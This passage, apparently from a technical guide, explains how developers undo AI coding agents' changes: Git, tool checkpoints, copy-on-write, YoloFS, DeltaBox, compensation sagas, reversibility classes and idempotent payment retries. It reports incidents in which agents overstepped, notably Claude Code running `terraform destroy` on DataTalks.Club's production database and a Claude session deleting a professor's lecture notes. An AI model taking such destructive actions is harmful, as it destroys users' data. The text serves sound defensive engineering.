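The agent next tests how the billing program handles a crash, using the branch with invented data. Three subscriptions are due, and a substitute payment service records each charge in a ledger. The substitute records the second charge but cuts the connection before replying, which crashes the program. After a restart, the ledger contains four charges instead of three.

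The billing program saves an invoice only after the payment service replies, so it had no record of the second charge and made it again. The new database rule couldn't prevent this, because the program had saved only one invoice for that subscription. A mock that approved every charge would not have exposed the fault.

The agent changes the program to send an identifier, made from the subscription and the month, with each charge. Some payment services recognise a repeated identifier and return the earlier result without charging again. The agent sets up the substitute to do the same, and the ledger shows three charges. Because the agent chose the substitute's behaviour, the team also runs the test in the payment company's test mode to confirm that the real service behaves this way.

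The developer reviews the crash test and adds it to the protected tests. For the final run, a separate service creates two new branches, one with the invented data and one with a masked copy of production. It applies the migration to both and runs the tests on the agent's committed code. A separate program counts 60,000 invoices in the masked copy both before and after the migration. It also finds that 12 of them are now marked as duplicates and that the ledger contains three charges. The change passes and the service deletes both branches, but the company still has to refund the customers it charged twice.

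## Undoing changes to files and running environments

Separating test data from production protects customers, but an agent can still damage the code it is working on. To undo the damage, a developer needs an earlier version of the files and sometimes the earlier state of running programs. Git can often restore the files. Newer research systems can return a running environment to an earlier state in a few milliseconds.

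### Git commits and worktrees

A Git commit saves the current version of the files that Git tracks. If the developer commits before the agent starts, `git reset --hard` with the commit's identifier returns those files to that version, whether the agent changed them with its editing tool or with a shell command.

Git has no copy of untracked files, which are files that nobody has added to it, so it can't restore them if the agent deletes them. The same goes for files that the project lists as ignored, which Zhong and colleagues point out are often sensitive or large. Git doesn't cover files outside the repository either.

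Resetting erases any uncommitted edits by the developer along with the agent's. It also leaves behind files the agent created but never added to Git. `git clean` removes those, but it deletes the developer's untracked files too. Pushing the commit to another machine first keeps a copy safe from any command that damages the project's `.git` folder.

A worktree is a second project folder connected to the same repository. The agent can work there on its own branch while the developer's folder, including any uncommitted edits, stays unchanged. To reject the work, the developer deletes the worktree. According to OpenAI's *Worktrees*, Git allows a branch to be open in only one worktree at a time, so one agent can't change which commit the branch points to while another is using it. Each worktree has its own files, dependencies and build caches, which take up a lot of disk space, so the Codex app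 tries to limit how many exist.

A new worktree contains only committed files, so an ignored settings file may be missing. A worktree is also just a folder, so without a sandbox, a command that names the developer's original folder can still change it.

### What the built-in checkpoints restore

Many coding tools also save checkpoints, earlier states that the user can restore without having made a commit. Some save only the files that the agent's editing tools change. According to Anthropic, Claude Code works this way and creates a checkpoint at every prompt. VS Code saves affected files before each request, but Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that restoring them doesn't reverse completed terminal commands.

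Other tools save the project folder in a shadow repository, a second Git repository that doesn't affect the developer's own Git history. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a coding agent that saves the folder after every edit or command. Gemini CLI saves it just before running a file-changing tool that the user has approved, according to Google's *Checkpointing*. Docker's *Snapshots* describes a similar feature in Docker Agent, Docker's program for running agents.

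Suppose an agent is midway through a session on a small Python project. It changes `prices.py` with its editing tool, then runs a shell command that rewrites `report.py` and deletes `draft.md`, which the developer never added to Git, and `.env`, which holds passwords and which Git ignores. Both Python files were in the last commit. Going by the documentation, the developer could recover the following files by returning to the state before the edit.

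| Method | `prices.py` | `report.py` | `draft.md` | `.env` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git reset | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Code | Yes | No | No | No |
| VS Code | Yes | No | No | No |
| Docker Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it is over 2 MiB | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Gemini CLI does well here partly because the edit to `prices.py` triggered a checkpoint, which happened to capture the other files before the shell command changed them. Google's two examples of tools that trigger a checkpoint are both editing tools, so a session that used only shell commands might have no recent checkpoint. Gemini CLI's checkpoints and Docker's snapshots are both off by default. Docker's snapshots also follow the project's ignore rules, which is why `.env` is lost.

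Claude Code's checkpoints also miss most edits by subagents, the helper agents that take on part of a task. Rewinding skips files that are links to other files, including some that the package manager pnpm puts in a project. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints of a session and deletes them after about 30 days by default. Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's toolkit get similar coverage, since Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* lists only three editing tools whose changes the toolkit tracks.

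Restoring a whole folder can undo the developer's own work. In May 2026, rewinding in Copilot CLI returned the entire workspace to its earlier state. GitHub warned that this removed manual edits, deleted every file created since, and could not be undone. Copilot CLI now restores only the files that Copilot changed, and skips any that no longer match what it last wrote. This protects the developer's edits but can leave some files restored and others not, so the code may not run until someone sorts out the skipped files.

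The newer design also skips files larger than 10 MB and saves nothing for a turn that changes more than 500 files. GitHub's page on it still includes the warning from the old design, and doesn't make clear whether a file altered by a shell command counts as one that Copilot changed. Cursor's documentation is similarly ambiguous. Cursor wrote in 2025 that its checkpoints track the agent's changes and not manual ones, but didn't mention shell commands, and a 2026 reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3* says they still work the same way. Developers who rely on either tool could first have the agent delete a worthless file through the shell, then check whether a rollback restores it.

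Saving more often takes more storage and time. Cline suggests turning checkpoints off in very large repositories if they slow the agent down. Hermes Agent saves a snapshot only before edits and before shell commands that it recognises as destructive, such as `rm`. Because it judges commands by their text, it can miss destructive ones. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that the feature is now off by default because most users never rolled back and the stored copies accumulated.

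Cline claims that with checkpoints, mistakes do almost no lasting harm. That may be true of a bad edit inside the project, but 42% of the harmful cases in the study of 290 public reports involved damage outside it. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes checkpoints that also cover connected databases, which is possible because Replit hosts both the databases and the code.

### Copy-on-write

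Copying a large project before every command is slow. Copy-on-write, which Neon uses for database branches, also lets two versions of a file or a program's memory share data until one of them changes.

Suppose a folder contains a 900 MB dataset, `sales.csv`, and a 10 KB program, `report.py`. To save a checkpoint, the filesystem makes both files read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top of them. Programs see the two layers as one folder. When the agent edits `report.py`, the filesystem first copies it into the upper layer, and the edit changes only that copy. When the agent deletes `sales.csv`, the filesystem adds a small marker to the upper layer that hides the file but leaves it intact in the lower layer. Discarding the upper layer undoes both changes, regardless of the dataset's size.

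If the agent instead changes one line of `sales.csv`, a simple layered filesystem has to copy the whole 900 MB file before making the change. Some filesystems avoid this by sharing files in small blocks. With 4 KiB blocks, they usually copy only one or two blocks for a one-line change.

Memory works in a similar way and is divided into pages that are usually 4 KiB each. When the kernel duplicates a program, both copies start out using the same pages, which the processor treats as read-only. The first time either program writes to a page, the processor interrupts it and the kernel makes a private copy of that page. If the duplicate of a 1 GiB program changes 100 of its 262,144 pages, it needs 400 KiB of extra memory instead of another 1 GiB.

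A checkpoint made this way shares stored data with the current version, so it can't replace a backup. A disk failure would destroy both. PocketOS similarly lost its database and backups together because they were on the same volume.

### Restoring files when a command fails

A harness can also restore files automatically. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Boyang Yan, 2025) bases this approach on database transactions, which either complete or have no effect.

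The harness first checks each command against lists. It runs commands listed as safe, such as `ls`, and blocks those listed as destructive, such as `rm -rf /`. Before any other command that could change files, such as `pip install`, it copies the whole workspace. It then runs the command and reads its exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. If the code is zero, which normally means success, the harness keeps the changes and deletes the copy. Otherwise, it restores the files from the copy.

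This works well for a package installation that fails halfway and leaves a mixture of old and new files. But an exit code shows only whether a program completed its job, not whether the job was a mistake. For example, `rm -r src` returns zero after deleting a project's source code. If that command isn't on the blocked list, the harness keeps the deletion and then removes the only copy that could have reversed it.

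The rule can also discard useful work. A test suite normally returns a non-zero code when it finds a bug. The harness would then restore the workspace and erase any logs or screenshots the tests had saved there, which the agent might need to diagnose the bug. The harness could avoid both problems by keeping each copy for a while after a successful command and letting the agent or user choose when to restore it, but this would use more disk space.

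Yan timed one package installation at 4.69 seconds without this protection and 6.51 seconds with it. That is an increase of 1.82 seconds, or 39%, although Yan reports 14.5%. Copying the 250 MB workspace took most of the added time. A workspace ten times as large would probably add about 18 seconds to every such command.

In the tests, the harness blocked all 20 listed destructive commands and restored the files after all 20 failures. However, there were only ten scenarios, and the agent ran on Minimind, a model with about 26 million parameters, far smaller than the models in commercial coding agents. The results confirm that the program follows its rules, but they are weak evidence of how many harmful commands from a capable agent would return an error and so trigger a restore.

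### YoloFS

YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, holds back every change until the user accepts it, so it doesn't rely on exit codes.

Suppose the agent runs a code formatter whose script also deletes two documentation files. When the formatter opens a source file to rewrite it, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and directs the agent's later reads and writes to the copy. When the script deletes the documentation files, YoloFS records that they no longer exist in the agent's view. The real files haven't changed, so the user's own programs can still open them.

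YoloFS writes each change to a journal as it happens. When the formatter finishes, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal as a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent notices the missing documentation, it can return to the snapshot before the command. YoloFS also keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them if the reversal was a mistake. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes, and only the user can accept or reject them.

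Ordinary layered filesystems can hold back changes in the same way, but they need another layer for every snapshot. In the researchers' tests, OverlayFS, the standard layered filesystem on Linux, slowed down on some operations as snapshots accumulated, and it failed at about 50 snapshots. YoloFS keeps one map of the current files and leaves the history in the journal, so further snapshots don't slow down ordinary work. On a series of changes to the Linux kernel's source code, it ran about as fast as a normal filesystem, apart from 3.5 extra seconds at the end to accept more than 100,000 files.

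Restoring a snapshot can't undo the reading of a password, so YoloFS also controls access to files. Unlike Bubblewrap and Landlock, it can pause a program that tries to access an unexpected file and let the user decide whether to allow it, because YoloFS handles every file operation itself. It denies access if the user takes too long.

The researchers tested whether agents would use the lists of changes to correct themselves. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. Some commands were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs whose code the agent couldn't easily inspect. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, got no special instruction to look for damage.

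With YoloFS, Claude Code detected the damage and reversed it in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one of these, it detected that a code style checker had deleted two files, identified this as unusual, and rolled back. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user about the remaining one.

In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes but accepted them because they seemed to fit the job. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. The changes were still waiting for the user's approval, so the real files were safe. The test had no human reviewers, so it is unknown whether a user would have caught the changes.

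The projects were deliberately small, with 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. A real build can change thousands of files, which would make one wrongful deletion much easier to miss.

A second test measured interruptions on 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as moving or deleting a file.

| | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
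| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of times Claude Code had to stop and wait for the user, without making it less reliable. Codex stopped as rarely because it let commands write freely inside its sandbox, where YoloFS would have held the changes for review. The count excludes the final review that YoloFS requires. A program allowed access at every prompt, so the test didn't measure whether people make better decisions when the prompt names a file instead of a command.

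### Why files and memory have to go back together

YoloFS restores files but not running programs, so a program can still hold bad data after its file is restored. Suppose an agent reads a customer list from `customers.csv` into a Python session, merges the entries it takes for duplicates, and saves the result. It then finds that it has combined different people with the same name, so it restores the file. The session still holds the merged list, and the next time the agent saves from it, the restored file is overwritten.

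Restoring only the session leaves the original list in memory and the merged list, which has fewer rows, in the file. If code in the session then corrects an address in row 500 of the file, it may change the wrong customer's record.

The agent could avoid both errors by restoring the file, restarting Python and repeating every earlier step. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this approach on coding tasks. Each restore took 14.2 seconds on average, about half of it spent repeating commands and most of the rest restarting the agent and reloading its data.

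DeltaBox, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, saves files and memory together. It takes advantage of how little an agent usually changes in one step. In the searches analysed, a step altered an average of 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the files by size.

### One checkpoint and one restore in DeltaBox

DeltaBox runs inside a Firecracker microVM. Suppose the agent has just edited a function and run a test, and is waiting for the model's next instruction. No command is running, so the files and memory won't change during the checkpoint.

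The agent's process duplicates itself with fork, a standard Linux operation that uses copy-on-write. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and keeps it as a template. At the same time, its filesystem makes the current writable layer read-only and puts a new, empty one on top. Unmodified OverlayFS would have to disconnect and reconnect the filesystem to do this, which isn't possible while programs have files open, so DeltaBox uses a modified version that can switch layers while in use. In the background, DeltaBox writes the changes in memory to disk, in case it later has to discard the template.

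A DeltaBox checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds on average, including 8.87 for the fork. The agent doesn't have to wait for it, because it runs while the model prepares its reply, which takes far longer. The connection to the model belongs to a separate process that DeltaBox doesn't duplicate, so the reply can arrive as usual.

If the next edit breaks the program, DeltaBox can restore the checkpoint. It stops the agent's process and switches the filesystem back to the layers it had at the checkpoint, again with an empty layer on top. Meanwhile, it forks the frozen template to create a new agent process, which receives no instructions until both steps are complete. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. If DeltaBox has discarded the template to save memory, it instead loads the process from disk in 9.29 milliseconds.

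Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with E2B and CubeSandbox, two products that save the whole virtual machine. They ran all three on their own server.

| | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |

E2B also runs on Firecracker, so its times can't be due to a slower kind of virtual machine. It has to pause, save and resume the virtual machine. After a restore, it spends most of the time waiting for the agent inside to respond. DeltaBox keeps the machine running and replaces only the agent's process and files.

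This speed comes with weaker coverage. DeltaBox doesn't save the guest kernel or any files outside the task's repository, so a change to the system's settings would survive a restore. Parallel attempts also share one virtual machine, so an attempt that crashes the guest kernel would stop the others too. E2B and CubeSandbox usually give each attempt its own virtual machine. Like the other tools here, DeltaBox can't undo a change to an outside database.

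Background programs slow DeltaBox down somewhat. Fork copies only one thread (a single line of execution within a program), so if the agent has left other threads or processes running, DeltaBox can't use a template and has to restore from disk instead. This may be common in web development, where agents often keep a server running while they work.

### Trying several solutions from one starting point

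The difference between a two-millisecond rollback and a half-second one matters when an agent rolls back dozens of times in one task, though a developer who undoes one bad edit a day would hardly notice it.

Suppose an agent needs four minutes to build a project and load its test data before it can reproduce a bug. It saves a checkpoint, tries a fix, and finds that the fix breaks something else. Restoring the checkpoint brings back the original files and loaded data, so the agent can immediately try a second fix without leftover changes from the first affecting the result. Three attempts need four minutes of preparation in total instead of twelve.

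Some agents use tree search, in which they try different actions from a saved state, test the results, continue from the most promising one, and return to an earlier state if that approach fails. Dong and colleagues ran tree searches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real open-source projects. Each search had 30 rounds and averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores.

At E2B's average speeds, that comes to about 40 seconds of saving and restoring per search. With DeltaBox, the restores add about 0.05 seconds, and the checkpoints happen while the agent is already waiting. When the researchers replayed 12 recorded searches, managing saved states took 39% to 51% of total time on E2B and CubeSandbox, and 1% to 2% on DeltaBox.

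The agent can also make the attempts in parallel. DeltaBox can create up to 64 copies of one prepared environment, in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each, and every copy gets its own writable layer. The agent then keeps the copy with the best test results. Companies that train coding models also need many identical environments, because a model in training attempts each task repeatedly.

The replayed searches used model choices recorded in advance, so the experiment measured time and not the number of bugs fixed. Faster restores also don't reduce the cost of the model use that extra attempts require. Extra attempts make weak tests riskier too, because an agent that tries 64 fixes and keeps one that passes is more likely to keep one that passed by luck. This makes the final run on protected tests more important.

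Memory limits how many states the agent can keep. Each frozen template keeps the pages that have changed since it was frozen. Without a limit, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can cap the number of templates and delete those that the search can no longer return to. It can also skip the checkpoint after a command that only reads files, and repeat the command later if necessary. In one set of measurements, 77% of checkpoints followed such commands.

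### Copying a live environment without special privileges

DeltaBox needs a kernel module inside its virtual machine, and many companies and universities don't let users install modules or run virtual machines on shared computers. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA that needs neither.

TimeTravelContainer builds on gVisor, the program that imitates a Linux kernel. gVisor keeps its records of processes, open files and connections in an ordinary program instead of a normal kernel's protected memory, so TimeTravelContainer can copy them without root access or help from the host's kernel. It duplicates all the processes and threads in a running container, along with their files and internal network connections, so background programs don't force it to use a slower method, as they do in DeltaBox. It also runs on recent Macs, and on Windows through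 its Linux subsystem.

TimeTravelContainer can copy a running session of Cadence Innovus, a commercial chip-design tool, faster than the usual method, in which an agent saves the session to disk, starts Innovus again and loads the saved session. In tests, the copying time fell from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 for one processor design and from 185.7 seconds to 3.01 for a larger one.

This 84-fold improvement applies only to making the copy. The researchers replayed fixed sequences of commands without a language model, so the times exclude model inference. They also note that Innovus spends minutes at a time routing the wires on a chip, which takes up most of a full run. For a second tool, KLayout, they timed complete tool calls. Small designs ran about twice as fast, and ten rounds on the largest design took 2.5 hours instead of 23.7, because the usual method reloaded the tool for every check.

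None of these results measure ordinary coding. A small web server or test suite usually starts in seconds and uses far less memory than the 5 GB of a single Innovus session, so copying it live would save much less. Agents would also have slower file access under gVisor. The results also don't show whether TimeTravelContainer is faster or slower than DeltaBox, because the two were tested on different programs and against different baselines.

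The memory savings may be more widely useful. Six copies of the Innovus session used 12.2 GB in total after each had made and tested some changes, compared with 27.9 GB for six separate sessions. Guo and colleagues also let users pause an idle copy, or write its private pages to disk to free the memory. A developer could keep one paused copy to return to while the agent works in another.

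## Effects that a rollback does not reverse

A checkpoint covers files and programs on the machine where the agent works. If the agent sends an email or pays a bill, the result is in another organisation's system, and restoring the checkpoint doesn't change it. Someone then has to repair the damage separately, if it can be repaired.

### Restoration, compensation and irreversible effects

Suppose an agent edits a private settings file, creates a cloud server, emails a customer, and publishes a log that contains a database password.

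The developer can restore the settings file exactly if the harness saved the old version and nobody has acted on the new one. Deleting the server, by contrast, stops the charges, but the company still pays for the hours it ran. The deletion is compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one nobody can undo.

Whether a correction can make up for a sent email depends on its content. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. That works if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it contained another customer's bank details, because the recipient has already read them.

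Publishing the password is also irreversible, because changing it doesn't recover data that someone has already copied.

Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken a wrong but compensable action, even a better planner can't avoid the burden of compensating for it. Developers can reduce that burden only by changing the tools or the workflow, for example by adding an undo operation or leaving irreversible steps until last. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a similar proposal two years earlier in *GOEX*. They suggest, for example, saving a copy of an email before deleting it so that the user can get it back. Where no undo exists, they suggest limiting the possible damage, for instance by letting the agent read email but not send it.

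### Compensating for a failed deployment

A deployment that uses several companies' services usually can't work like a database transaction, in which all the changes take effect or none do, because no single database controls them all. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called the saga for long-running database jobs. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga breaks the job into small transactions, each with a compensating operation. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating operations for the steps already finished.

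Suppose an agent is deploying a new service that emails receipts to customers.

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a cloud server | Delete the server |
| 2 | Register the server with the payment company, which then notifies it of every payment | Remove the registration |
| 3 | Send visitors to the new receipts page | Send them to the old page again |

When step 3 returns an error, the harness first checks where visitors are going, because the change may have taken effect before the connection failed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) also makes the point that an error message alone doesn't prove that nothing happened. Here, visitors are still reaching the old page, so only the first two steps need compensation.

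The harness removes the registration before deleting the server. If it deleted the server first, the payment company would briefly keep sending customers' details to an address that the cloud provider might give to someone else. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes the general rule, in which the system waits for each call to finish before starting the next and, after a failure, compensates for the completed calls in reverse order.

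After the rollback, the company still owes money for 20 minutes of server time. During those minutes, the new service emailed receipts to 14 customers, who may have received a second one from the old service.

Compensation can fail, for example because the agent's credential allows it to create servers but not delete them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission for an action should include permission to compensate for it. *Agent libOS* (2026) instead treats compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. The first rule makes a half-finished repair less likely, but it also gives every agent that can create servers permission to delete them. A credential that can delete only the servers created during the current task would avoid most of that danger.

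The repair is also harder if a second agent has started storing data on the new server, because deleting the server would destroy that agent's work.

Some effects can wait until the whole task has passed its checks. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back external effects until then and releases them together. An email announcing the new receipts page could wait, but the agent can't delay creating the server, because the next step needs the server's address.

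### The five classes in "Can You Undo It?"

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of reversibility, which a harness could use to decide when to ask for approval. The examples in the table apply the paper's definitions to the actions above and a few others.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a file | Act freely |
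| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a cloud server | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to a system | Ask each time |
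| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists | Emailing a customer, publishing a password | Never act without explicit authorisation |

They put any deliberate message to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete it later. This is stricter than how Zhai and colleagues treat email, and safer for a program that can't tell whether a message contains confidential information.

A rollback can restore the earlier state exactly only if three conditions hold. The earlier state must exist in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Whoever is undoing the action must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outside party must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log that lists every deleted record may meet the first condition, but the agent may still lack permission to put the records back.

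Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. Of the 203 tools that can change something, 57% were irreversible and only 15% allowed exact restoration.

These labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance, and the only review of them was not independent. Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggested ratings in batches. Of the 148 tools he rated, 75 ratings matched the draft label, 67 were higher, meaning more cautious, and six were lower. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, and he kept only one of them in that class, so the share of tools that allow exact restoration could be well below 15%.

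### Restoring over someone else's work

Undoing an agent's edit can do damage, even with a perfect saved copy, if another person has since changed the same file. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. In each situation they used four versions of the file, and all four gave the same result.

| Method | Nobody else edited the file | A colleague edited another paragraph | A colleague edited the same line |
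|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Removes the agent's edit | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Restore only if nothing has changed since | Removes the agent's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Three-way merge | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's | Leaves the file alone |

A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to identify who changed what. Where the two sets of edits overlap, it can't separate them, so a person has to decide what to keep.

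Undoing a Git commit caused a similar problem. The commit tool's documented undo moves the branch back by one commit. In the test, a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, so the undo removed the contributor's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. The contributor's file was still on disk. Checking that the agent's commit was still the newest prevented the mistake.

The same undo also failed when the agent's commit completed a merge of two branches. It restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. The draft registry had put this tool in R1.

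Another test used SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that compared only the states before and after would have passed.

SQLite's `ROLLBACK` command couldn't reverse the agent's change to an existing row because the tool had already committed it. The researchers instead recorded the old value and restored it only if the row still held the agent's value, so that they didn't overwrite any newer change.

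The Git and SQLite tests covered 16 situations, with two versions of each. The researchers chose these situations to expose particular weaknesses, and made the changes one after another. The results show that these losses can happen, but not how often.

### When a restored agent repeats an action

Suppose an agent pays a supplier's $500 invoice, and its machine crashes before the next checkpoint. The harness restores the agent to the moment before the payment. The restored conversation contains the instruction to pay but no record of the payment, so the agent pays again.

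In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B. The agent repeated its action in all 10 sessions restored from a checkpoint and in none of the 10 sessions that weren't restored. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools and found reports of related problems in all of them, including repeated emails and charges.

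A payment service can detect a repeated charge by its request identifier, as in the billing example. Conventional programs save the identifier and send it again when they retry. After a rollback, a language model writes the request again and may generate a new identifier, in which case the service treats the request as a second payment. The simulated bank had this kind of duplicate detection, but it did not prevent duplicate payments.

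The harness should therefore create the identifier from facts that stay the same, such as the supplier and the invoice number. An identifier based on the amount and date could block the second of two genuine $500 payments made on the same day. A suitable identifier makes the payment idempotent, meaning that repeating the request has no further effect, but only if the receiving service checks for duplicates. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* notes that a record on the agent's side can't replace that check.

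A record on the agent's side is still useful for services that don't recognise identifiers. It must be stored outside the checkpoint, or restoring the checkpoint would erase it. The harness writes an entry before it sends the payment and adds the bank's reply afterwards. When a restored agent tries to pay the same invoice, the harness finds the entry and returns the saved reply. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a system called Crab that returns saved responses for the same reason.

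If the crash came after the payment but before the reply, the record shows that the payment started but contains no result. The harness then has to check with the bank whether the payment went through. If the bank offers no way to check, a person has to find out before the payment is retried.

A restored agent may also make a slightly different request. Zheng and colleagues suggest having a second model compare the new request with the record. If only the identifier or the time has changed, the harness would return the saved reply, and if the recipient has changed, it would block the request until someone explicitly starts a new line of work. They have not built this, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request.

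Restoration can cause the opposite problem, in which the agent loses track of something it created. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that requests a new cloud credential and fails before recording its identifier. After the restoration, the agent requests another credential, and the first stays active with nobody managing it. A record outside the checkpoint would at least show that the agent had made the first request.

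A rollback may also leave an agent holding a one-time approval that it has already used. The service that accepts approvals should therefore keep its own list of used ones.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Records and identifiers prevent repeated actions, but they don't bring back deleted data. For that, someone needs a copy that the agent couldn't delete.

DataTalks.Club runs free courses for people who work with data. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes how the company lost its database. Its systems ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and Grigorev managed them with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages.

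On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website with the same Terraform configuration. Claude had advised him to keep the two projects apart, but combining them saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating everything again. He noticed and stopped it, then told the agent to delete the duplicates.

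Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems. The agent then said it would be cleaner to delete the resources through Terraform, and it ran `terraform destroy`. The command deleted the network, the servers and the production database, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

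Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a set-up mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake alone produced only duplicates. For the deletion to happen, the agent also had to have permission to destroy production, and a person had to find its explanation reasonable.

AWS automatically took a snapshot of the database every night, but the same command deleted the snapshots. Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

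He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage and has turned on AWS's deletion protection. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. He reviews Terraform's plans and runs its commands himself. These measures would probably have prevented the February loss. He points out, though, that someone can still turn off deletion protection from the command line, so an agent with full control of the account could too.

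### Backups beyond the agent's credentials

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. Crane reported that PocketOS also lost its database and the backups stored with it in a single request. The safest arrangement is a separate cloud account that copies the data on a schedule. The agent has no credentials for that account, so a command in production can't affect the copies already there. Grigorev explained in an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* why limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

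Restoring a nightly backup loses every change made since the backup ran. If it runs at 2:00 and an agent deletes the database at 22:47, almost 21 hours of work is gone. Point-in-time recovery reduces that loss. The database host keeps a full copy and a log of every later change. To recover, it loads the copy and repeats the logged changes up to a chosen moment, such as 22:46. The log also has to be stored where the agent can't access it.

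Returning the whole live database to 22:46 can erase work done since then, just as restoring the old text file did. Suppose the agent deletes only the orders table, and customers keep updating their addresses until someone notices at midnight. It is better to recover the 22:46 version as a separate database and copy the missing orders back from it.

Hosts keep this history for a limited time, often only days, so it may be gone before anyone notices the damage. In the study of 290 public reports, users noticed the harm late or never in nearly a fifth of cases. Keeping an occasional copy for months allows recovery in some of these cases at little cost.

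Delayed deletion is simpler. The service hides the data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period, during which the owner can cancel. As the PocketOS deletion showed, the delay has to cover requests from programs too, and the agent must not have permission to skip it. The company pays for storage a little longer. Delays are less suitable where a customer has a legal right to have data erased promptly.

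A copy outside the agent's reach also seems to have saved the files of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (6 November 2026), he had asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox.

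Dropbox stores deleted files on its servers for a limited period, so a user may be able to recover files that an agent deleted from a laptop. Syncing alone would not protect them, because Dropbox copies deletions to all of the user's devices. An agent that can only change files on the laptop can't remove the server copies, but one logged in to the user's Dropbox account might be able to.

### Asking only before irreversible actions

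Many actions are easy to undo, so a harness could run those without asking and request approval only before the irreversible ones. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught more of the planted commands early in a session, so users who see fewer prompts might read them more carefully.

Waghmare and Sufi's results don't show such a reduction. They applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs, mostly of agents doing customer service and office tasks. Their own rule requires approval before R2, R3 and R4 actions, and before an agent that has read data contacts an unapproved outside address. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have required approval 1,904 times. A simpler rule requiring approval before every change would have done so 1,895 times.

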